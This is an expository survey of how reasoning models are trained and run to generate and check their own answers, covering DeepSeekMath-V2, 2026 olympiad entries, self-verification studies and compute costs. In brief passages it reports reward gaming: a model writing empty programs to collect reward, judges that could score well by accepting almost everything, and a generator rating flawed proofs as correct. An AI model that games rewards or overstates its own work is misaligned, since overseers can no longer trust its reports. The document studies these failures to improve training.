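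The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed just as accurate. But the meta-verifier also supplied the reward, so some of the gain may come from the verifier adapting to the meta-verifier's scoring.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

Shao and colleagues next used the verifier's score as the reward for a proof generator. The generator could repair a proof when given the flaws an outside verifier had found. But when asked to write and assess a proof in the same output, it tended to rate the proof as correct even if the verifier easily found mistakes. A single-run system built on this generator would have stopped too early.

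They therefore had the generator write a proof followed by an assessment in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts. For an output in the right format, the reward is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the generator's own score and m the meta-verifier's score for the assessment. The table gives some cases, assuming that m is 1.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
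|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model gets no reward for calling a worthless proof correct, but a reward of 0.24 for admitting that the proof failed. The reward for a correct proof is much larger, so training favours outputs in which the model finds and fixes a flaw before finishing.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new labelled examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. They sampled many analyses of each new proof and had the meta-verifier confirm or reject every reported flaw by majority vote. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof got a 1. The remaining proofs were sent to experts or dropped from the data set.

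In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The process still depends on the mathematicians' original scores, so DeepSeekMath-V2 needs a verifier in training even though it does not need an answer key.

The two roles also shared weights. Each round's generator started from the verifier's weights, and from the second round on, the verifier started from a model fine-tuned on both roles.

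### One model as writer and judge

The simplest way to use the finished model is close to a single run. A difficult proof can exceed the model's limit of 128,000 tokens, so the model may find flaws in its proof but have no tokens left to fix them. A small outer program then returns the proof and the assessment to the model and prompts it for a better version. The program stops when the model gives its own proof full marks or after eight attempts.

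Shao and colleagues tested this on 31 problems that the olympiad's organisers had considered for 2024, running 32 separate sequences for each. The average quality of the final proofs rose substantially as they allowed more attempts. The proof that the model itself scored highest was also much better than the average one, so its scores were a useful guide to quality. However, the researchers graded these proofs with their own verifier, and they had trained the generator against earlier versions of it.

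For the hardest problems they used a much larger search:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of a problem and analyses each of them 64 times, which makes 4,096 analyses.
2. The harness selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight analyses, preferring those that report flaws.
3. The model writes a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs, and these join the pool.
4. The harness repeats the selection and revision for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 checks.

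Repeated checks help when the model can detect a flaw but often misses it. If each of the 64 analyses independently misses the flaw 90% of the time, all of them miss it only about 0.1% of the time. If each misses it 99% of the time, all 64 miss it and the flawed proof passes 53% of the time. If the model can't detect the flaw at all, extra checks don't help.

Human experts graded the resulting proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad. It also solved four from China's 2024 national olympiad and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 of 120 points, compared with 90 for the best human. On problems it failed to solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

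This is strong evidence that one model can fill both roles, at least when a separate verifier has helped to train it. It is much weaker evidence that the model can replace the harness, because Shao and colleagues report no scores for single attempts at these contests.

A later system, MaxProof, allows that comparison. It runs a similar search with M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. According to Engineer's Codex, a newsletter about software, M3 scored 27 points in one attempt at the 2025 olympiad and 35 with the search. On the 2026 United States olympiad, it scored 26 alone and 36 with the search. In both cases, the search raised M3's score from below the gold threshold to above it. The search writes 32 proofs, keeps the lowest of four scores for each and runs for up to ten rounds. It revises each surviving proof both by patching the reported errors and by trying a different approach.

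### NVIDIA's entry in 2026

NVIDIA's official entry at the 2026 olympiad gives the most detailed account of how such a search uses its computation. Moshkov and colleagues built the system on Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model with 550 billion parameters that uses 55 billion of them for each token. The system had no formal checker, tools or internet access.

The system used three checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. One was the public release. Another was fine-tuned on about 415,000 examples written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, more than half of which involved checking proofs. The third was trained by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that the public release solved in one to three of four attempts. Its reward followed DeepSeek's design but left out the self-assessment term, which had a weight of 0.24. Moshkov and colleagues don't report a test of that choice, so it remains unclear how much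 the term contributes when a harness already does the checking.

The search for each problem had four stages:

1. Each checkpoint wrote 16 proofs from each of eight prompts, for a total of 384. The prompts suggested different strategies, such as proving small lemmas first or looking for counterexamples.
2. The fine-tuned and reinforced checkpoints each judged every proof eight times. The harness accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks.
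3. If no proof passed, the harness took up to 16 of the best and sent each, with up to eight critiques, to all three checkpoints. This produced up to 192 revisions per round, for up to seven more rounds.
4. The three checkpoints scored each finalist 48 times in total on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7, and the harness submitted the proof with the highest average.

The system scored 30 points, one more than gold required. Four of its proofs earned all seven points, and those for problems 3 and 6 earned one point each. By the time all six submitted proofs were available, the system had generated about 707 million tokens, including those for verification. Finishing the rounds already under way and continuing on the unsolved problems brought the total to 2.31 billion tokens.

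Token use varied greatly by problem. Problem 1 took 5.6 million tokens and problem 2 took 227 million. Three of the four fully correct proofs came from the first round, so they needed only sampling and selection. The fourth, for problem 2, needed a revision.

All six proofs were ready within 100 minutes, and none improved during the remaining hours of the contest. Moshkov and colleagues left the search running afterwards. After more than eight hours, it found a better proof of problem 6, to which human mathematicians unofficially gave four points. The proof of problem 3 never improved.

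### Why a second checkpoint helped

Moshkov and colleagues also tested the design on 30 problems worth 210 points in total. When one checkpoint did all the writing, judging and revising, the public release scored 162, the fine-tuned checkpoint 165 and the reinforced checkpoint 180. The full system scored 188. A jury of three outside models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the proofs.

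The best single checkpoint therefore came within eight points of the combination. The runs did not use equal amounts of computation, so the researchers also compared different ways to use the first round. The table shows the scores of the top-ranked proof for each problem, with the reinforced checkpoint as the only judge.

| First-round attempts per problem | Tokens used for writing | Score out of 210 |
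|---|---|---|
| 128 reinforced | 0.76 billion | 135 |
| 256 reinforced | 1.59 billion | 139 |
| 128 reinforced, 64 fine-tuned | 1.55 billion | 159 |
| 128 reinforced, 128 fine-tuned | 2.36 billion | 159 |

Doubling the reinforced checkpoint's attempts added 4 points, while using about the same number of tokens for attempts by the fine-tuned checkpoint instead added 24. The two checkpoints solved partly different problems. When each made 128 attempts, the judge accepted proofs for 18 problems: six from both checkpoints, seven only from the reinforced one and five only from the fine-tuned one. Another 128 attempts by the reinforced checkpoint solved just one of those five.

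This follows from the coverage formula. If a checkpoint solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, going from 128 attempts to 256 raises its chance of at least one success from 12% to 23%. A different checkpoint that succeeds in 2% of attempts has a 73% chance with 64 attempts. The fine-tuned checkpoint had learned from another company's model, which probably gave it approaches that the reinforced checkpoint rarely tried. Yue and colleagues had also found that distillation from a stronger model raised coverage where reinforcement did not.

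The second checkpoint also made the judging stricter. Moshkov and colleagues tested several panels on 300 proofs, chosen to include many difficult cases, and again used the outside jury's scores as the standard.

| Judges and rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Public release, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforced, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
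| Reinforced and fine-tuned, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Reinforced and fine-tuned, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

Wrongly rejecting a proof does much less harm than wrongly accepting one. The four out of five correct proofs that are rejected stay in the pool, where the harness can still revise them or submit one at the end, whereas accepting a wrong proof ends the search for that problem.

On its own, the fine-tuned checkpoint accepted eight wrong proofs. A second judge is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and the reinforced checkpoint rejected six of the eight. The public release was more lenient, and eight judgements from it would have caught only two.

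Several more elaborate designs brought no benefit. One gave the model a summary of the lessons from all earlier attempts at a problem before each revision. A single long chain of thought is supposed to offer a similar advantage, since the model can learn from its failures. On 51 hard problems, progress was faster with the summaries at first, but after ten rounds of revision the harness had accepted proofs for 42 problems, compared with 44 without them. Asking for one proof that combined the best parts of four others didn't help either.

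An early draft with a serious gap can still contain the right idea, so quick checks can discard useful work. When the harness used three quick judgements to choose which first-round proofs to keep, it discarded the ancestor of an eventually accepted proof in 44% of the problems tested.

### Mistakes that every judge misses

At the end of the contest, the system's own judgements implied a total of about 32 points. The outside jury later graded the proofs and gave about the same total, but the official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, where the system and the jury both gave too much credit to proofs that earned one point each. Because the jury's models came from three other companies, Moshkov and colleagues conclude that AI judges share a blind spot.

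The evidence for this is limited. The two proofs were overrated by only about two points in total, and the internal judges had never accepted either as complete. So the models detected that the proofs were incomplete but underestimated how much was missing.

A clearer case comes from the 30 test problems, where the strict panel accepted 25 proofs. The outside jury gave 23 of them full marks, one 6 points for a small formal slip, and one 0. The proof that scored 0 wrongly assumed that rearranging the columns in the problem made no difference, and a counterexample refuted its answer. All three Nemotron checkpoints had given this proof full marks in all 24 of their judgements.

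Here the outside jury caught an error that the related checkpoints had all missed. The generator and its judges came from the same base model, so they probably shared the assumption that led to the error. This is a drawback of replacing a separate verifier with the generator or a closely related model. Judges from other companies reduce the problem, but the olympiad results suggest that they don't eliminate it.

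### The entrants with full marks

Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), earned official scores of 42 in 2026, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, AI entrants received the problems after the students had finished and had a time limit, and Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human intervention.

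Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, attributes Xiaohongshu's result to its model dots-note-3.0. DataNorth AI's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) explains that the company ran a branch of the model inside an internal harness, which generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The company released a different version to the public.

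Huawei entered an agent built for the contest. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌* (Zhong, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT168, describes three parts: one turns a problem into a formal representation, one reasons at length and goes back to check intermediate results, and one calls tools for algebra and geometry. Huawei's system therefore had some exact checks that NVIDIA's lacked. Neither company has published enough detail to show how much its tools or its outer program added.

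Much simpler set-ups also did well on the same problems. In *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, the software company Cline gave several models only a tool for submitting a solution. But it ran multiple attempts and counted the best score on each problem, so its results are closer to coverage than to what a user would get from one run.

Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5 is the best evidence for a single-run system. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the prompt asked for a rigorous proof, and Claude worked without a harness or tools and within a limit of 256,000 tokens. It wrote four independent solutions to each of the six problems, and a panel of three models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, which Anthropic had chosen in advance, and gave each 7 points.

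One of the solutions came from a retry with less reasoning effort, because an earlier attempt had run out of tokens. The retry was a small amount of outside help, but nobody selected the solution for being correct. The model's training data ended in May 2026, two months before the contest. Anthropic ran the test, and two of the three models on the panel were its own. Since AI judges can miss the same errors, the six human grades are more convincing than the 18 AI verdicts.

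Six solutions of 256,000 tokens each total about 1.5 million tokens, compared with the 707 million that NVIDIA's system generated to reach 30 points. The two systems used very different base models, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of Claude Opus 5, so the ratio is weak evidence about the efficiency of harnesses in general. Still, by July 2026 a strong enough model could write olympiad proofs reliably without an outer search. A harness can't improve on 24 correct solutions out of 24, so it could only help such a model on harder problems.

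## Training one model to judge its own answers

A model that misreads a problem while solving it may misread it again while checking the answer. If so, a harness that drops the separate verifier will spend compute on judgements that repeat the generator's errors. The usual reply is that checking is easier than solving, so a model can recognise correct answers it would rarely find. DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade its own proofs, but its training relied on a separately trained verifier. Other researchers have tested how well one model can judge its own answers with less help, mostly on code and on mathematics with numerical answers.

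### Early attempts at self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again using the review. Earlier work had reported large gains from this procedure, but it had used the answer key to stop once the answer was right, which kept the model from changing correct answers. With the key, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on the GSM8K word problems and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

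Without the answer key, two rounds of review lowered GPT-3.5's scores to 74.7% and 41.8%. GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% on 200 of the word problems, and Llama-2 from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to about three quarters of the word problems, but when it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than corrected a mistake. Rewording the review request did not reverse the losses.

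Huang and colleagues also found that two other reported gains disappeared in fairer comparisons. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers scored 83.0% on GSM8K after writing nine responses in total, while a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. In a writing task, the review prompt included instructions missing from the original prompt. When the researchers moved those instructions into the original prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8% and self-correction reduced this to 75.1%.

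*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on tasks that a short program can check exactly. GPT-4 had to make 24 from four numbers, colour the points of a graph so that linked points differed, or plan how to stack blocks. A fourth task, Mystery Blocksworld, disguised the block problems by renaming everything in them. GPT-4 judged each of its solutions in a separate call and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the study replaced GPT-4's judgement with an exact verifier that reported the first error. It also tried repeating the original question, with no feedback, until the exact verifier accepted an answer.

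| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as judge | Exact verifier with feedback | Exact verifier, 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Graph colouring is a good test of the claim that checking an answer is easier than finding one, because finding a colouring can take a long search, while checking one only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each link. But GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop kept discarding good solutions and often ended with a worse one. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected about 15% of correct plans and accepted about 19% of faulty ones, which was accurate enough to improve its score.

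Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from many guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the feedback matters little. Their Blocksworld results fit this conclusion less well, since feedback on the first error did 19 points better than fresh attempts. Both studies tested models without specific training in checking answers, so they leave open whether such training could fix the problem.

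### Measuring the gap

Song and colleagues defined the generation-verification gap and measured it in several families of pretrained models. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had a model judge each answer once and calculated how much accuracy rose when they kept only the answers with good scores. For the smallest models, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every way of asking for a judgement. When the prompt asked for reasoning followed by a score, the relative gap grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining.

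The gap also depended on the task. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and filtering by its own judgements changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point. A model that never learned a fact has little basis for checking an answer about it. On 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26% but did not help the smaller models in its family. A Sudoku solution is easy to check in principle, but a model still has to do the check correctly.

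Self-judgement also soon stopped providing useful information. When Song and colleagues trained models on answers the models themselves had accepted and repeated the process, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among many samples fell too, perhaps because the models failed to recognise rare correct answers.

The models in those measurements had no training in long reasoning. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models, including newer reasoning models, on nine benchmarks. They subtracted the generator's accuracy from the share of accepted answers that were correct. Because of the ceiling on imperfect verifiers, this difference is the most that resampling until the verifier accepts can gain. Models gained least from judging their own answers, more from a judge in the same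 family and most from one in another family. More accurate models gained no more from judging themselves than less accurate ones did.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do much of their checking before they answer. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The phrases alone are weak evidence, but if the explanation is right, a small gap can mean that the model already gets the benefit of a separate judging call within a single run, rather than that it judges poorly.

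### Reusing the solver's attempts

Reinforcement learning from checkable answers produces a large supply of attempts labelled right or wrong, and developers normally use them only to improve the solver. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, used the same attempts to teach the model to judge. Their method, RL^V, shows the model a problem and one of its solutions, asks whether the solution is correct, and trains it to output "Yes" or "No" to match the label. The combined objective is

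J = J_solve + λ · J_check,

where J_solve is the usual reinforcement objective, J_check measures how well the model predicts the labels and λ sets the balance between them. When answering a new question, the model generates many solutions, and the harness uses the probability of "Yes" for each one as its score in a weighted vote.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, RL^V needed only an eighth to a thirty-second of the baseline's test-time compute to reach the same accuracy on competition problems. With 512 samples, its accuracy was 4% higher. The baseline had the same reinforcement learning but no training as a judge, and was prompted for the same one-word verdict. The figures therefore measure the value of training a model to judge, but don't show that a shared model beats a separate verifier.

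Sareen and colleagues compared RL^V with a separate verifier trained on the attempts saved from the same run, and the two were about equally accurate. RL^V's advantage is therefore practical, because the developer has no second model to store and run.

Sharing weights can also make the model worse at solving problems. With the reinforcement learning algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1, raising λ increased the model's accuracy as a judge from about 50%, which is chance on the balanced test, to about 80%, but reduced its accuracy as a solver from about 54% to 35%. With another algorithm, judging improved by a similar amount, and solving was best at a middle value of λ. Whether one model can do both jobs well therefore depends on details of the training.

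### Rewarding correct verdicts

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, used reinforcement learning to train one model to solve problems and judge its own solutions. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A simple reward for correct verdicts worked badly because, once the model became good at solving problems, most of its solutions were right and it could score well by accepting nearly all of them. The researchers therefore varied the reward with the problem's difficulty. If G_c of G attempts at a problem are correct and G_i are incorrect, accepting a correct attempt earns 2G_i/G and rejecting an incorrect one earns 2G_c/G.

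Suppose six of eight attempts are correct. The judge earns 0.5 for accepting a correct attempt and 1.5 for rejecting an incorrect one. It earns 3 in total if it accepts all eight or rejects all eight, and 6 if it judges every attempt correctly. It can therefore earn more than 3 only by distinguishing correct attempts from incorrect ones.

The table compares ways of choosing among 16 answers from the trained models. The outside verifier was a process reward model with 8 billion parameters.

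| Selection method | 7B model, MATH500 | 7B model, AIME 2025 | 1.5B model, AIME 2024 | 1.5B model, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote weighted by the model's own verdicts | 87.2% | 19.0% | 57.7% | 37.7% |
| Majority voting | 86.0% | 21.7% | 52.0% | 36.7% |
| Best-of-N with the outside verifier | 85.0% | 16.7% | 46.3% | 33.7% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the outside verifier's poor results to a mismatch. Reinforcement learning changes how a model writes its solutions, and a verifier trained on more ordinary solutions may not judge the new ones well. That is plausible, but the comparison also changed the selection rule from a weighted vote to best-of-N, which can do worse than plain voting even with a verifier trained for the task. A weighted vote using the outside verifier's scores would have separated the two explanations. The comparison also tested only one outside verifier, which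 is too few to support a claim about outside verifiers in general.

The verdicts were only moderately reliable. The 7-billion-parameter model judged 87.2% of its MATH500 solutions correctly, but it solves about 84% of those problems, so accepting every solution would have done nearly as well. The smaller model judged 56.7% of its AIME 2024 solutions correctly, about the same as if it had rejected them all. Its weighted vote still beat majority voting by nearly six points, because a weighted vote uses the probability behind each verdict and can benefit from a weak signal across many samples. Judging used 24% as many tokens as solving for the larger model and 35% as many for the smaller one.

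### Does learning to check improve solving?

If checking and solving draw on the same skills, practice at one should help the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* by training some models only to solve problems and others only to judge their own answers. They used Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The judges saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers and earned a reward when their verdict matched the answer key. A third group alternated between periods of solving and checking. The table shows average single-attempt accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks, with average output length in brackets.

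| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to check | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% (1,604 tokens) | 21.7% (1,227 tokens) | 22.7% |
| 3B | 28.5% (3,273 tokens) | 29.5% (1,936 tokens) | 29.4% |
| 7B | 38.9% (4,458 tokens) | 38.4% (1,152 tokens) | 40.3% |

Models trained only to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues believe that these models check their work when they have reason to, rather than as a routine. They support this with a test that gave models partial solutions containing mistakes inserted by GPT-4.1. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to check recovered from the mistakes much more often than the one trained to solve.

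Another explanation is that judging a proposed answer often requires working through the problem again, which gives the model practice at solving it. Both explanations could be true, and either would make learning to judge answers useful to a single-run system.

Training a model to solve problems did less to make it a better judge. It left the smallest model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions almost unchanged, at 46%, while training to check raised it to 62%. The 3-billion-parameter model became a worse judge after training to solve. But at 7 billion parameters, both kinds of training helped by similar amounts, raising accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8% and 69.5%. The asymmetry may fade in larger models, which the researchers did not test.

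How the two tasks are combined also matters. When Chen and colleagues mixed solving and checking within each update, as Zhang and colleagues had done, their largest model averaged 37.2%, lower than when it was trained on solving alone. Alternating between the two tasks worked better, though the checking phases add to the computation needed for training. None of these tests included a separate verifier.

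### Comparing answers in pairs

The judges described so far all score one answer at a time, and such scores often bunch together. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming problem on which a model gave 12 of its 16 programs the top score of 10, although only four were correct. The program it selected was too slow for large inputs. When the model saw two programs side by side, it could identify the faster method.

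Comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 calls, so V1 runs a shorter tournament. Every answer first meets a minimum number of opponents. The harness then mostly pairs answers with similar records, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, because those comparisons are the most informative about the ranking. In each comparison, the model rates both answers from 1 to 10, and the harness weights the result by |r_A − r_B| / 9, with a small minimum for near-ties. If an answer wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 6 to 7, the weights are 6/9 and 1/9, so its weighted win rate is 86% instead of 50%.

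On the CodeContests programming benchmark, the open model gpt-oss-20b scored 73.3% when it chose among its 16 programs by comparing them in pairs, and 66.1% when it scored them one at a time. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model also did better with pairs when both methods were limited to 64 calls in total for solving and judging, averaging about 45% on programming benchmarks compared with 33% for separate scores. The equal limit matters because part of a gain like gpt-oss-20b's could come from making more judging calls. On 300 software repair problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 26.3% with its first patch, 28.3% after scoring eight patches separately and 33.3% after comparing them. It was given only the problem descriptions and the proposed patches, and a harness that also ran tests might have caught some of the same faults with less computation.

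Singh and colleagues then trained a model to solve programming problems and compare its own solutions. They converted each rating to a number between 0 and 1 and rewarded it only if it fell within 0.2 of the true value, which was 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. Without that threshold, the model learned to give every solution a middling score. It also learned to earn rewards on pairs of wrong solutions by writing empty programs, which were easy to rate correctly. The researchers prevented this by training only on pairs with at least one correct solution.

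The resulting model scored 6.5 to 7.3 points higher on three programming benchmarks than one trained to score each solution separately, when each model chose from 16 programs using the method it was trained on. Each model had the same amount of training data, with eight outputs per problem split equally between solving and judging. But the experiment compared only versions of the same model, so it doesn't show how a separate verifier would have done.

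### Checks that need a tool

Some checks stay unreliable in small models even after training. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model checked sums of three-digit numbers less accurately as the sums grew longer. Letting the model write and run code for the check removed most of the decline.

Kang and colleagues built a verifier with two stages. The small model first writes a program to check the calculations in a solution, and the harness discards the solution if the calculations are wrong. A copy of the same model with a few added weights, trained to imitate a larger verifier, then scores the remaining solutions. When choosing among 64 answers, the 1-billion-parameter model did better on MATH500 than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model giving a single answer. A 1-billion-parameter scorer with the code check also did better than an 8-billion-parameter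 scorer without it. The code check didn't help on the hardest problems or in geometry, where solutions more often fail for reasons other than arithmetic.

Tools can also provide facts that the model lacks. On history questions, the model's accuracy in choosing among its answers rose from 27.3% to 32.7% when it could check them against passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and to 38.7% with documents that GPT-4o had written for the purpose. This fits the near-zero gap that Song and colleagues measured on trivia, since rereading an answer adds no knowledge.

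### What the harness still does

RL^V sampled up to 512 answers per question, and the other systems typically sampled between 16 and 64. All of them use the same weights to generate and judge answers, so they remove the second model but keep the generator-verifier procedure.

Training a model to judge answers also improved its results on one attempt without selection, which are the results relevant to a single-run system. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 43.0% of AIME 2024 problems in one attempt, compared with 37.7% after training only to solve problems. Singh and colleagues found gains of 2.7 to 8.7 points on their three programming benchmarks.

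These gains are smaller than the harness's. Sampling 16 answers and taking a weighted vote raised the same model's score from 43.0% to 57.7%, while a plain majority vote would have reached 52.0%. A model trained to judge itself therefore still had much to gain from comparing several attempts. However, the harness used more than 16 times as much computation, so its larger gain doesn't make it more efficient.

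### Shared errors and familiar ones

The case for a separate verifier depends on its errors being independent of the generator's. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, and an independent verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. About 93% of the accepted answers are right. Now suppose the generator judges its own work, and half its errors come from a misreading that it repeats when checking, so it accepts those answers as often as right ones. Then only 73% of the accepted answers are right. Requiring an answer to pass three checks raises this only to 75%, because answers based on the misreading still pass as often as right ones.

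Lu and colleagues' results fit this account. Among the models they tested, better solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers or those of models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Verification also helped less when the verifier's own solutions were more similar to the generator's.

Shared errors may not explain the whole pattern. A strong model's remaining mistakes are probably subtle and hard for any judge to catch. The results for other families also average over many generators, and a strong judge will find more to correct in weak generators' answers. A cleaner test would have equally strong models from different families judge the same answers.

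A verifier does better on the kinds of mistake it has seen, and the case for a shared model rests on this. Singh and colleagues found that a model trained to compare its latest solutions judged better than one trained on solutions that its starting version had written in advance. But a developer can also train a separate model on the same data. Sareen and colleagues did this, and their separate verifier matched the shared one.

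A capable outside verifier can also make up for being unfamiliar with the generator's solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no special training on the solutions in Zhang and colleagues' study, judged 90.2% of the MATH500 solutions correctly, compared with 87.2% for the model that wrote them. On AIME 2024, the figures were 64.3% and 56.7%. Claude is a far stronger model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of independence, but it counts against the idea that outside verifiers fail mainly because the solutions are unfamiliar. A verifier of similar size from another model family, trained on the generator's attempts, would be both independent and familiar with the solutions. None of the joint-training experiments included one.

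## One long chain, parallel branches and what each costs

A harness that compares 16 answers uses at least 16 times the computation of a single answer, so a fairer comparison would be with one chain of reasoning 16 times as long. Even with the same number of tokens, the two differ in number of operations, waiting time and memory use, and they fail in different ways.

### Equal tokens, unequal costs

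To produce a token, a model multiplies its activations by its weights, which takes about two operations per parameter however long the text is. It also uses attention to compare the new token with every earlier one, and this work grows with the text. For a model with P parameters, n layers and activations d numbers wide, a chain of L tokens takes roughly

2PL + 2ndL²

operations, leaving aside the prompt. Splitting the same tokens among N separate chains leaves 2PL unchanged but divides 2ndL² by N.

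One chain of 64,000 tokens needs sixteen times as much attention work as sixteen chains of 4,000 tokens each. The difference in total work is smaller. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the long chain takes about 2.0 × 10^15 operations, about twice the 0.96 × 10^15 that the short chains take together.

The long chain also takes sixteen times as many steps in sequence. At 100 tokens per second, it finishes after nearly 11 minutes, while sixteen short chains running side by side at that speed take 40 seconds. Running them together slows each one, but not by much. Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) explain in *ParaThinker* that generation usually spends more time moving data from memory than doing arithmetic, and parallel chains can share each loading of the weights. In their test of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, sixteen chains took less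 than twice as long as one of the same length. A server already busy with other users' requests has less spare capacity, so it would gain less from running chains in parallel.

*Second Thought* (2026) points out that a harness that needs every answer also has to wait for the slowest branch. In *Parallel-Probe*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the eventual majority answer first took the lead, on average, at 31% of the longest branch's length. Their harness regularly collects each branch's current answer, drops branches whose answers keep differing from the majority, and stops once the majority is stable. With 64 branches from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, this shortened the longest chain by 36% and cut total tokens by 22% without reducing accuracy.

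Memory use depends on whether the chains run together or one after another. A model stores two vectors per layer for every token it has processed, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In the example model, this cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 34 gigabytes for the long chain. Sixteen short chains running together need the same amount, but running them one after another takes only about 2 gigabytes. Many newer models use designs with smaller caches.

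Parallel chains also share a prompt, so the server needs to process it only once. With a 20,000-token prompt and sixteen chains, sharing saves 300,000 tokens of processing. Many commercial providers also charge less for cached text. A separate verifier can't use the generator's cache, because different weights turn the same text into different vectors. In a shared-weights system, the judging calls can reuse the cache if they begin with the same text.

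### The verifier's bill

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports how many tokens a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model uses to solve programming contest problems and to judge its own solutions without running them. A solution averaged about 60,000 tokens and a verdict about 10,000. Each solution received eight verdicts, so checking it took about 80,000 tokens, more than writing it took. By contrast, the small discriminative verifier tested on AIME 2025 added only 2% to the computation.

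When the harness chose among eight solutions, increasing the verdicts per solution from one to eight raised accuracy modestly, from about 43% to 48%, and doubled the number of tokens at those lengths. Coverage was about 54%, so the model's verdicts still failed to identify some of its correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that verdict quality limited the system more than the number of verdicts.

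### When extra training pays for itself

A developer can avoid the cost of a harness by training a model to do as well in one run. The training pays for itself after

extra training cost / (harness cost per question − single-run cost per question)

questions. Suppose the training costs an extra $1 million, the harness costs $1.20 per question and the trained model costs $0.20. Each question then saves $1, so the developer breaks even after one million questions. After 100,000 questions, the trained model has cost $10.20 per question including its training, and after ten million it has cost $0.30. Jones's exchange rate between training and search in Hex leads to a similar threshold, measured in operations.

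The formula assumes equal accuracy. If the single run fails on an extra 2% of questions and each failure costs $20, the saving drops to $0.60 per question and the threshold rises to about 1.7 million questions. The developer no longer has to pay to train a verifier, which lowers the threshold. A new base model can make the investment obsolete before it pays off.

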